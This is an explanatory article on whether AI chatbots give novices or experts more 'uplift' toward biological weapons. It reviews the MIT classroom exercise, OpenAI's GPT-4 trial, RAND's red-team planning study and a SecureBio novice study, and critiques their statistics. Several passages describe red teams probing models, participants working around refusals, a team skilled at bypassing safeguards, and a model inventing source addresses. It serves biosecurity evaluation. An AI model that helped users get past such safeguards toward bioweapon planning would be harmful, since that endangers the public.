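# Whether AI answers help novices more than experts in dangerous fields

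## For whom "it is already online" is true

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on a great deal of scientific text, so they can explain much of biology and chemistry, including some that bears on weapons. Since 2023, AI developers, governments and biosecurity researchers have tried to work out how much this help matters, and to whom. A common reply to their concern is that the information is already online. That is roughly right for a trained virologist, who can find the papers and read them, but it may be quite wrong for a beginner.

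The dispute is over *uplift*, researchers' term for how much better people do with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet alone. Researchers measure uplift in trials. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a typical one in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group, the *internet-only group*, had basic internet resources. The other also had Claude, without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded both sets of plans against a detailed rubric, and uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

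A *novice* here is someone with little or no laboratory experience in the field, and an *expert* has a doctorate or equivalent practice in it. A *partly trained person* is between the two, such as a biology undergraduate or a scientist from a related field. A *wet lab* is a laboratory where people handle real biological materials rather than work on a computer. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as how to tell at a glance that a cell culture is unhealthy.

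### The argument that models only repackage

In its simplest form, the argument is that developers train models on public text, so a model can provide only what was already public. *AI Biorisk*, a commentary from early 2024, said that nobody should expect a model on its own to produce new scientific insights. The same month, staff at the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) wrote in *Risks of AIxBio* (2024) that models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon because they offered no information beyond what was already on the internet. A bad actor might use a chatbot to learn quickly which mutation speeds the spread of a virus, the staff wrote, but published papers already identify that mutation. The policy institute RAND (2024) had just reported that the troubling outputs in its own trial mostly mirrored material that was easy to find online. By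 April, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was treating the matter as nearly settled, and argued in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024) that people who picture chatbots as gatekeepers overstate how hard the information was to get in the first place.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made a more careful version of the argument. It examined *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to that from existing tools, and found no good evidence that the models of the time added much. It also made a second point, which people often confuse with the first. Getting information is an early step of many, and someone who has it still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to cause harm with the result. A chatbot's explanation supplies none of these directly. This would be true even if a model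 taught a novice something found nowhere else, and only wet-lab trials can test it properly.

Developers still make the first point about newer models. When biosecurity experts told the New York Times in April 2026 that chatbots had given them detailed and alarming answers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Developers have also written the argument into their safety rules. Under the framework that Amazon applied in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the danger threshold only if its instruction gives "material uplift" beyond public tools or research, and only if a non-expert could then reliably produce and deploy a weapon.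 Read literally, the framework would keep a model below that threshold if it helped only experts, however much it helped them.

Comparisons with what is "already available" have begun to include AI models in the baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and concludes that Beam's marginal contribution to biological-weapons capability is immaterial. That may be a fair way to judge a single release, but it provides little evidence about whether novices gain from models, because both sides of the comparison use a model.

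### What stands between public and usable

But a fact can be public and still be of no use to most people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that a large group of researchers prepared for governments, accepts that the relevant information is on the internet but adds that models let novices find it and put it in context faster than searching would. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, reports the finding that a lack of lab access and expertise limits people more than a lack of information does, but warns against complacency because even a small drop in the technical barrier could multiply what malicious people can do. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a stark difference between typing a question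 and getting all the information put together, and having to search for the pieces and probably failing.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* and denies that all the information was ever online. He writes that genomes are free to download, but that certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how are not on Google. He also writes that by the end of 2023, models were supplying more than Google could for some parts of the process. He gives no data for that last claim in the essay, and for obvious reasons he does not name the steps. Readers therefore have to take his account partly on trust, although his company sells both the models and the safeguards.

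The more modest reply is that even if no steps are secret, someone still has to do the work of *integration*, which means finding scattered sources, judging them, and combining them into one usable answer. Experts tend to forget about most of this work because they no longer notice doing it.

The first obstacle is vocabulary, because search engines work best for people who know what a thing is called. The Transformer reporter, who has a doctorate in a neighbouring field, neuroscience, tried looking up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and got stuck on catalogue numbers and confidence scores. A chatbot could have defined every term on the page. Even so, the reporter thought that piecing together enough of it to do anything would have been exhausting.

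Next, someone has to find the sources and rank them. An expert often remembers the paper, or at least the research group, and knows whose results others have repeated. To a novice, a journal article, a supplier's leaflet, a student thesis and a confident forum post can look equally reliable. Sources may also disagree, as when two laboratories report different conditions for the same procedure because they used different materials. An expert can usually say which differences matter. A novice can pick one account or blend the two, but the blend may be worse than either.

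The hardest part for a novice is what published methods omit. Scientists write them for their peers and leave out what every peer knows. A novice cannot search for the missing piece because nothing on the page shows that it is missing. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) highlights that a model, unlike a search engine, can point out variables the user did not know to ask about, as well as combine many sources and explain them to a non-expert. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, had this experience when he tested a chatbot for its developer. According to SFist, he said, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it."

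Relman is an expert, which complicates the view that experts need no help. People know only a narrow range of things from memory. One hypothesis about the failed biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, is that its lead scientist did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it makes. His doctorate was in virology, so bacteria were outside his field.

Still, the contrast holds for most of the list. Within their own field, experts supply the vocabulary, the sources and the ranking from memory, and can settle most conflicts and notice most gaps. Novices can search, though badly, and mostly can't do the rest without teaching or a lot of time. A patient novice might do much of this work unaided in a year, so what looks like ability in a trial that lasts an hour or a weekend may partly be speed.

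### Substitution and complementarity

A model attempts all of this work at once, but some of it is harder for the user to check. A novice can check a technical term by searching for it and seeing whether sensible pages come up. If the model settles a conflict between two papers or leaves something out, only someone who already knows the field is likely to notice a mistake. Whether novices or experts gain more therefore depends on which matters more, the work the model does or the user's ability to check it.

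The first is *substitution*, in which the model supplies skill that the user lacks, so the least skilled gain most and the gap between novices and experts shrinks. Amodei has this in mind when he compares a model to technical support that talks a person of average ability through a process that might otherwise go wrong. He believes that current models, without safeguards, are nearing the point where someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology could complete the whole process.

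The second is *complementarity*. Users need skill to question the model well and catch its errors, so skilled users gain most and the gap between them and novices widens. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Experts in adjacent fields might use a model to work in the field they don't know. Experts in the field itself, on this view, would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but little new basic competence. These are conjectures, and the review reports no trial that compares the groups directly. They also suggest a third possibility, a hump, in which people with intermediate skill gain most.

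In 2024, NSCEB staff judged that chatbots were sometimes very helpful and sometimes wildly inaccurate. The only risk they listed for an amateur with a chatbot was that novices might wrongly believe they had all the knowledge they needed. This is an odd security risk, because misplaced confidence would cause many attacks to fail, though it might also encourage more people to try.

A trial can distinguish between the two predictions. Under pure substitution, a novice with a model should do about as well as the model alone, and an expert with the same model should do little better than the novice. Under complementarity, the novice should do worse than the model alone, because of poor questions or misread answers, while the expert should do better than it. The result may differ by task, since the user's judgment matters more in dealing with a failed experiment than in answering a written question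 with one right answer. It could also change over the years, because an expert's ability to spot mistakes matters less as models make fewer of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among its evidence gaps a continuing debate over whether harmful capabilities mainly make skilled people more efficient or enable people with little prior knowledge.

Substitution has some support from educational psychology. Sweller, Ayres, Kalyuga and colleagues (2003), in *The expertise reversal effect*, reviewed experiments on teaching methods and found that techniques which work very well for inexperienced learners can lose their effect on experienced ones, or even do harm. They explain this by the limits of working memory, the information a person can hold in mind at once. Beginners have no stored patterns with which to organise new material, so guidance that integrates it for them spares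 them work they could not do. Experienced learners already have the patterns, so the guidance is redundant and they must spend effort reconciling it with what they know. A chatbot's assembled answer looks a lot like integrated guidance, but the analogy has limits. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* cautions that "expertise" in this research means narrow knowledge of a particular task, well short of high-level professional skill. The experienced learners in such studies may resemble a biology undergraduate more than a virologist. The effect also doesn't cover guidance that is sometimes wrong, which is the case complementarity is mostly about.

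### The MIT classroom exercise

The claim about novices entered the AI debate in June 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise in "Safeguarding the Future", a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). ("Dual-use" technology can serve both good and harmful ends.) The course staff split students and instructors who were not scientists into three groups of three or four, excluding anyone with graduate training in the sciences. Each group had one computer, one hour and several chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the latter capped at 25 questions. The groups had to find out whether the chatbots could walk a non-expert through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. At the end, each group reported what it had learned and how hard it had been to get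 answers.

By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens, outlined in general terms how someone might obtain them, and pointed the groups to published protocols. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have chosen the same protocols. They concluded that once scientists had credibly identified pandemic-class agents, models would make those agents widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". But they wrote that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the process reliably, and certainly not in an hour. They also noticed that the chatbots had left out a requirement for one of the four pathogens, an omission that an untrained reader would be unlikely to spot.

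The exercise is informative about what a chatbot would tell a beginner in 2023, and the speed is striking. But it provides almost no evidence of uplift because it had no internet-only group, which Peppin and colleagues called the missing "critical baseline". Nobody knows what three similar groups would have found in an hour with a search engine. The participants could also use search engines on their own devices throughout, so we can't tell which discoveries came from the chatbots alone. There was no expert group either, so the exercise can't show whether novices or experts gain more.

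Smaller problems with the study support the same conclusion. The participants had already heard experts lecture on biological risk, and Soice and colleagues describe them as highly intelligent, so they did not represent the general public. No one entered a wet lab. The researchers acknowledge most of these limitations. They call the exercise qualitative, with no pre-registration, repeated prompts or detailed records, and explain that they published it anyway because the results seemed worrying enough.

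Politicians were hearing similar warnings at about the same time, before the trials with proper comparison groups. Amodei told Congress in July 2023 that misuse of AI could soon cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology, and in November Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons", as Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts. Two days before her speech, the White House issued an executive order on AI that called for evaluations of whether AI lowers the barriers to such weapons.

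### Three ways to measure a gain

Even a perfect trial would leave the question of who gains more partly open, because "more" has several meanings. An invented example shows how far they can diverge. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and suppose that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at another. A person whose chance at each step is *p* then completes the plan with probability *p*¹⁰. Give a novice and an expert the same model:

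| | Chance per step | Chance of completing the plan | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% → 60% | 0.10% → 0.60% | about 6 | 0.5 |
| Expert | 90% → 95% | 35% → 60% | about 1.7 | 25 |

The novice gains far more by ratio, improving sixfold while the expert's improvement is less than a doubling, but the expert gains fifty times as much in percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, so a writer can support either conclusion without misreporting any numbers. The comparison also depends on the measure for a single step: the novice gains ten points and the expert five, but the model removes a fifth of the novice's failures and half of the expert's.

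The third measure counts people whose chance of success crosses some threshold. If the threshold is an even chance, the expert crosses it and the novice stays far below it, but if it is one in two hundred, only the novice crosses it, because the expert was already above it. The answer also depends on how many novices and experts would ever make an attempt, since about fifty such novices would add as many expected successes as one such expert.

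Chan and colleagues apply the same distinction to states and other well-resourced groups. They say these groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. They ask evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of user.

Some trials report a fourth figure, the odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for the first. If a model raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, people succeed 1.6 times as often, but the odds of success rise from one-to-one to four-to-one, so the odds ratio is 4. Reading that as "four times as successful" more than doubles the apparent effect.

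The same arithmetic supports the chain argument of Peppin and colleagues. If the model raises a novice's chance of success to an expert's 95% on nine of the ten steps, but the tenth requires skilled handwork and stays at 10%, the whole plan succeeds about 6% of the time. Without the model, if the novice has a 50% chance on each of those nine steps and the same 10% on the tenth, the plan succeeds about 0.02% of the time. The improvement is huge, but the plan still fails in about fifteen of sixteen attempts.

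It also shows how easily a trial can miss or exaggerate a gain. On a graded test, an expert who already scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most ten points, so the novice's gain looks larger by comparison. An all-or-nothing task can instead understate the novice's gain. If a trial put 100 of the novices from the table in each arm, about half the time nobody in either group would complete the plan, and the results would not show a true sixfold improvement.

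## The 2024 planning trials with experts, students and mixed teams

Two trials in January 2024 included an internet-only group, which the MIT exercise lacked. Both tested 2023 models that developers have since replaced, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The trials are still useful because their participants differed in training, which allows at least a rough comparison of who gained. Both reported no significant uplift, and people later cited them for stronger claims than they could support.

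### Biologists and students with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional wet-lab experience. The other fifty, the "student" cohort, had taken at least one university course in biology. The researchers randomly split each cohort into two groups of 25, one with access to the internet alone and the other with access to the internet and GPT-4.

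Every participant answered the same five written research questions. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, had divided the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and wrote one question for each. The questions concerned different agents and processes so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for a single weapon. After a lesson on getting good answers from language models, participants worked alone in proctored sessions of up to five hours, and half finished within about three.

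A virologist from Gryphon graded the answers out of 10 for accuracy and for completeness, without knowing which group had written them, and a second expert confirmed the grades. Accuracy measured whether an answer contained every key step, and completeness measured whether it included the tacit details needed to carry out those steps. The accuracy scale was harsh because people who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it.

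Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts with only the internet, while the gain for students was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so they do not establish that the model helps experts more than students. The model did not save either group time, make the questions feel easier or lead to more original answers.

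### The argument over the correction

By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. When there is no real effect to find, about one in twenty tests at that standard will still give a false alarm, so anyone who runs many tests will get some. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests each result has to pass at 0.5%. OpenAI tested every measure on every task in both cohorts, so each result had to meet a very strict threshold. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if the researchers had assessed only total accuracy, and so made no correction. It does not specify whether this was true of the experts, the students or both.

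Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the correction unnecessary. He argued that it suits a fishing expedition, in which a scientist tries many comparisons and reports whichever one turns out significant. In his view, the obvious question from the start was whether the model made people more accurate, and a single test would have answered it. This argument seems right, though incomplete. OpenAI also acknowledged that standard statistics aim to avoid false positives, whereas in tests for danger a false negative may do far more harm.

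Marcus's argument was weaker when he turned to the number of people who scored at least 8 out of 10, the researchers' threshold for concern. More experts reached it with the model than without it on all five tasks, and he compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If random assignment happened to put a few abler biologists in the model group, that group could lead on every task. He also pointed out that four of 25 experts with the model reached the threshold on the formulation task, against one of 25 without it, and read this as experts being four times more likely to succeed with the model. But if the model had no effect and five of the fifty experts would have reached the threshold anyway, random assignment would still put four or more of them in the model group about one time in six.

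GPT-4 probably did help the experts to write better answers. OpenAI reported no test of whether it helped them more than it helped the students, and 25 people per group would be too few for a good one. An estimate of the difference between two gains is less precise than an estimate of either gain, because it includes the chance error in both. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points was just large enough to pass an uncorrected significance test, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 0.5 points. If the students' gain was equally uncertain, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of about 0.7. The actual difference was 0.63, which chance could easily produce.

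### Two cohorts, two versions of the model

The main problem is that the experts and the students used different versions of GPT-4, which a larger sample would not have solved. OpenAI had made a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, but for security reasons gave it only to the experts, who worked at a monitored site without their phones. The students used the standard version, with its safeguards.

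A keyword search found refusals in 30 of the students' conversations (about 10%) and three of the experts' (about 1%). A second count, in which GPT-4 classified the responses, found a narrower gap, with 28 refusals or errors for students and 17 for experts. Both counts include a few technical faults, and neither measures the full effect of the safeguards on the students, who spent a fair amount of time trying to get round them and may have held back some questions. The experts may have gained more because of their expertise or because their model was more willing to answer, and the trial cannot separate these two explanations.

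The versions differed in more than refusals. The research version wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more numbers, and cited sources with web addresses, some of which it had invented. Longer lists could raise a completeness score even if the user's expertise added nothing. The researchers suspected that the gains in completeness partly reflected how much people wrote down, since models produce long answers and people using a search engine do not always record every detail they find.

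The cohorts also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the model. About half the students used language models every day, and very few of the experts did. This ought to have favoured the students. OpenAI found no effect of past use on accuracy, but its sample was too small to settle the question. Only the experts had a proctor in the room watching their screens, so students in the internet-only group could more easily have used a chatbot unnoticed. There is no sign that any did, but it would have made the students' gain look smaller than it was.

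Most of the students would count here as partly trained people rather than novices. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than the researchers had intended. For this reason, OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from the students' results or from any comparison of the two cohorts. Later writers who cite the trial as proof that experts gain more are relying on that comparison.

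The results on magnification and formulation suggest the opposite conclusion. On those tasks, GPT-4 raised the students' accuracy to that of experts who had only the internet, as substitution predicts, and did so despite the refusals. But the experts' accuracy was not high, at least on formulation, where only one in 25 of them reached a score of 8 without the model. The initial gap between students and experts was probably also small. The students gained an average of a quarter of a point across the five tasks, so unless their scores fell on the other three, they gained an average of at most about 0.6 points on these two.

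OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes a trial that removed the confounder. The researchers randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a version that did not refuse. They published the pass rates only as a chart and gave little detail about the participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for Amazon that addressed the other problem, the overqualified students. For the biological part, the researchers required at least one relevant college course and excluded anyone who had completed a major or minor in the life sciences. Of the four CBRN domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), they confirmed material uplift only in the radiological.

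### What participants found without a model

OpenAI's trial also supports the claim that the information is already online. The researchers looked through the participants' search histories and concluded that online sources "have more dangerous content than we realized". Papers with detailed methods and troubleshooting advice were easier to find than they had expected, even for quite dangerous pathogens. Since bioterrorism has nevertheless been rare, they inferred that the bottleneck was more likely to be something else, such as access to a wet lab or expertise in fields like microbiology and virology. They added that wider access to physical technology could change that, for example through cloud labs, which carry out experiments for remote customers.

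The people who found this material so easily had all studied some biology, and half had doctorates in it. They were also answering questions that specialists had written for them. Much of integration is knowing what to ask, and Gryphon had already done that part. A beginner with only a vague intention has no such list of questions. The trial therefore shows that people with some training can easily find the pieces when they know which ones they want.

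The proposed bottleneck does not settle the dispute about novices either, because it combines access to a laboratory with expertise in virology. A chatbot cannot provide a laboratory, but it would supply the expertise if the substitution claim were true. This trial cannot show how much of that expertise a model can supply, because participants only wrote answers.

### RAND's fifteen teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whole plans rather than separate answers. Its 45 participants, 27 researchers from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, formed 15 *red teams* of three, which played the attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. A team could spend up to 240 hours on its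 plan, compared with about three hours for a typical participant in OpenAI's trial.

Twelve of the teams were mixed. The suggested makeup was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with experience of language models. In each scenario, one mixed team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model identified as LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Gupta and colleagues later described this as a test of GPT-4, but Mouton and colleagues deliberately did not name the models. Both models were from summer 2023 or earlier, and both had their safeguards on.

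Four biologists and four security specialists marked the plans from 1 to 9, the biologists for biological feasibility and the security specialists for operational feasibility. They met for two days to discuss their marks before finalising them. The main result was a viability score, the square root of the product of the two kinds of mark. This score penalises uneven plans, so a plan with 3 on both counts scores 3, but one with 5 and 1 scores 2.2.

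Mixed teams with the internet alone averaged 3.52. Those with a model did slightly worse, averaging 3.30, but if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time (*p* = 0.64). Teams with LLM A averaged 3.64 and teams with LLM B averaged 2.96, neither significantly different from the internet-only average. No plan came near the "satisfactory" band, which began at 7.

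The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points for the average difference, so the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have mattered, since it would raise the internet-only average by more than a fifth. Mouton and colleagues said they could have detected a difference of roughly one point, but would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect one of 0.22.

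Safeguards affected this trial as well. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. One team said the model saved time but seemed to offer nothing beyond the literature. LLM B gave more information but was slow, and its users had to check its answers. In the first scenario, the team with LLM B said it had got the information it needed, yet its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the twelve. The team may have trusted wrong answers, as complementarity would predict. Mouton and colleagues thought this possible, but they also thought the LLM B teams might have spent too much time checking answers, and they could not tell which explanation was right.

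### The teams without biologists

The other three teams all worked on the third scenario, and Mouton and colleagues chose them for their different backgrounds. Two "crimson" teams had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. A "black" team knew language models very well, including how to bypass their safeguards, but had no biology or operational experience. The researchers added the black team after seeing the mixed teams struggle to get useful answers.

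| Team in the third scenario | Resources | Viability (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Mixed | Internet and LLM A | 2.37 |
| Mixed | Internet and LLM B | 3.24 |
| Crimson | Internet and LLM A | 2.12 |
| Crimson | Internet and LLM B | 1.25 |
| Black | Internet and LLM B | 5.24 |

The crimson teams wrote the worst and third-worst of the fifteen plans. (The report's separate marks for the worst plan imply a score of 1.94 rather than 1.25, but it would still come last.) This is some evidence against strong substitution. If LLM B could have supplied the biological knowledge that its crimson team lacked, that team should have scored closer to the mixed team using the same model. The crimson and mixed teams that used LLM A did score close together, but mainly because the mixed team did so badly. Its biological mark of 1.25 was the lowest in the trial, below the crimson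 team's 1.50.

However, no crimson team worked with the internet alone, so the scores don't show how much using a model helped them. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and said that the question was not a primary focus of their research. The crimson teams also lacked experience with both biology and language models, and either gap could explain their results.

The black team, which had no biologist either, wrote the highest-scoring plan. According to its chat logs and the researchers' conversations with its members, it did well because they read the academic literature diligently and interpreted it well, not because of the model or any skill in getting round safeguards. The score may be generous, since the team started and finished late and only four specialists marked its plan. They also marked it without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' marks by more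 than half a point on average. Losing half a point would have put the plan in second place.

Even so, this result makes it less reassuring that the information is already online. People without a background in biology got further with published papers than almost every team that included a biologist. They were professional researchers with weeks to spend, so they hardly resemble the beginner in most accounts of the threat. But people without a biology background evidently vary widely in ability. Two teams without biologists used the same model in the same scenario and finished four points apart, while access to a model changed the mixed teams' average by about a fifth of a point.

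Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's composition appeared to matter more than whether it had a model. That is plausible, but they had only one or two teams of each kind, so they could not tell whether the difference came from scientific training, skill at reading research, motivation or chance in which three people worked together. To measure how uplift varies with expertise, they would have needed many teams of each background, with half of each group randomly assigned to use only the internet.

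### Walsh's criticism

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that both null results may have been overstated. He quoted RAND's conclusion that the models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", although its trial had tested only planning. OpenAI had reported at most a mild uplift in the accuracy of "biological threat creation", although its participants had only looked for information. He added that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

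He also thought that the scoring hid useful information. In OpenAI's trial, someone who made an early mistake but got everything else right could score about the same as someone who found nothing. In RAND's trial, plans might have failed for different reasons, and comparing those reasons systematically could have suggested where to put safeguards. Because RAND did not name its models, nobody could relate the results to the models' characteristics.

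Walsh got two details wrong. He wrote that OpenAI had used a single threat scenario, but the five questions concerned different agents and processes. He also thought the literature that the black team read so well was about language models, when it was about biology. The second error matters more because it makes the team's success seem to come from its expertise in AI.

His main objection holds, but it means that a planning study could either understate or overstate the risk. It may miss a danger that appears only when a model helps someone through a failed experiment, or it may measure a gain on paper that would disappear in the laboratory. The text of RAND's report was more careful than the line he quoted. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

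Later accounts did not always repeat this caution. Six weeks after Walsh's article, ITIF quoted the same line from RAND as a reversal of RAND's earlier tone, and used both trials to warn against premature regulation. Peppin and colleagues listed the two trials under "no statistically significant uplift", but also noted the small samples and the participants' limited range of expertise.

RAND later published a very different view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) used conversations with three 2024 models to argue that such models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and that safety assessments had relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They examined what the models would explain and, unlike the planning trials, did not compare groups of users with and without them.

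## Computer-based tests: novices with models against unaided experts

The planning trials of 2024 tested hardly any true beginners. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited people with degrees in subjects such as film and English literature and gave them several models from the first half of 2025. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The study came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. On some tasks, the researchers could also compare the novices with experts who worked without a model.

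### Ten beginners and 47 programmers

The researchers counted all 57 participants as novices because they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from outside the sciences. Over two months, these ten answered written and multiple-choice questions, with models on one task and only the internet on the next, so each person served as their own comparison, which is important in such a small group. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each to use models or only the internet, and most did a single long task. The screening was imperfect, since one internet-only participant wrote that they had drawn on past wet-lab work to answer a question.

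The tasks came from eight sets. The Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test contain practical questions about lab work, such as why an experiment failed. LAB-Bench covers skills like reading figures and working with DNA sequences, World Class Biology has research questions in several parts, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from the edge of human knowledge. The programmers did the other two, ABC-Bench (three coding problems) and Long-Form Virology (a design exercise in six parts). Time limits ran from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology.

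Participants with models could use as many as they liked and compare the answers. They sent a third of their messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest model, Claude Opus 4, came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. The internet-only group had to avoid the AI summaries that search engines add to their results. Every half-hour, people in both groups submitted a best guess and rated their confidence in it.

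### What 4.16 measures

Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by less. An accuracy of 5% means five right answers for every 95 wrong ones, or odds of 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%. Novices with models were therefore right about 3.6 times as often. This is fairly close to the odds ratio only because the novices' accuracy without models was so low.

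The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so a novice who starts at 5% accuracy would end up between 12% and 27%. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, objects that such people are still not very competent. That seems true, but the scoring was harsh. On the three Capabilities Tests, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as right only if it picks out every true statement and no false one.

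A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. If every question has five statements, and a person has the same independent chance of judging each one correctly, someone who judges 55% of statements correctly will get 5% of the questions fully right. Someone who judges 77% correctly will get 27%. Those results are close to the novices' actual scores on the Virology Capabilities Test without and with models. Their fivefold gain may therefore reflect a real but less dramatic improvement, from judging statements little better than chance to judging about three in four correctly.

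### The one task set without a gain

On Long-Form Virology, participants with models averaged 0.534 and those with only the internet averaged 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 15 people did the task. The group with models did significantly better on the fourth part, while the internet-only group did better on the second, third and fifth.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models helped less here because the researchers gave everyone the published paper on which the whole task was based. Participants received it for a two-hour learning period at the start, so they only had to interpret a single paper, whereas such a job would normally begin with a literature search. In its own summary of the study, Scale AI also says that supplying the paper probably reduced the benefit of the models.

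This fits the view that novices mainly lack the ability to integrate information, since the researchers had already done that step for them. The remaining work was patient reading, which people with a technical background and a search engine did about as well as people with models. One internet-only participant wrote that the task was manageable without a model because it involved little retrieving or summarising. The type of participant does not explain the result either, because people from the same pool averaged 0.167 without models and 0.778 with them on one ABC-Bench problem.

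But refusals could also explain it. *Novice Uplift?* argues that Long-Form Virology was the only task set likely to trigger the models' safeguards. When the researchers ran four models on it without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. If models refused the participants as well, the group with models had less help on this task than on the others. A version of the task without the paper would have tested the reading explanation directly, but the study did not include one. With seven or eight people in each group, chance could also have hidden a moderate gain.

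Zhang and colleagues warn about comparing people with models on this task. They accidentally left out of the participants' instructions a required section worth three of the ten marks for the last part, so they graded people on the other seven and models on all ten. They also scored refusals as zero, which lowered the models' average. We therefore cannot tell from these scores whether people or models were better at this exercise. The omission affected both groups of participants alike, so it does not explain why models failed to help.

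The most quoted finding about safeguards is that nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The researchers took this figure from participants' notes, so it includes anyone who had trouble and did not mention it. If *Novice Uplift?* is right that most of the questions were too benign to trigger a refusal, the figure is weak evidence of how well safeguards would work against a plainly dangerous request.

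Participants' own accounts give the integration view some further support. When asked what the models had been most useful for, 35% chose explaining concepts, 25% finding information and only 12% detecting errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest, however, that error correction might explain more of the gain, based on an automated analysis of participants' written responses. It estimated that access to models raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points. That estimate deserves little weight, because its confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points and, in the raw counts, only 17% of participants with models ever made such a correction.

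### The comparison with experts

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | published only in a chart | 0.253 | 0.325 |

Novices with models outscored unaided experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores, including the first two in the table. Experts still scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers the most general techniques.

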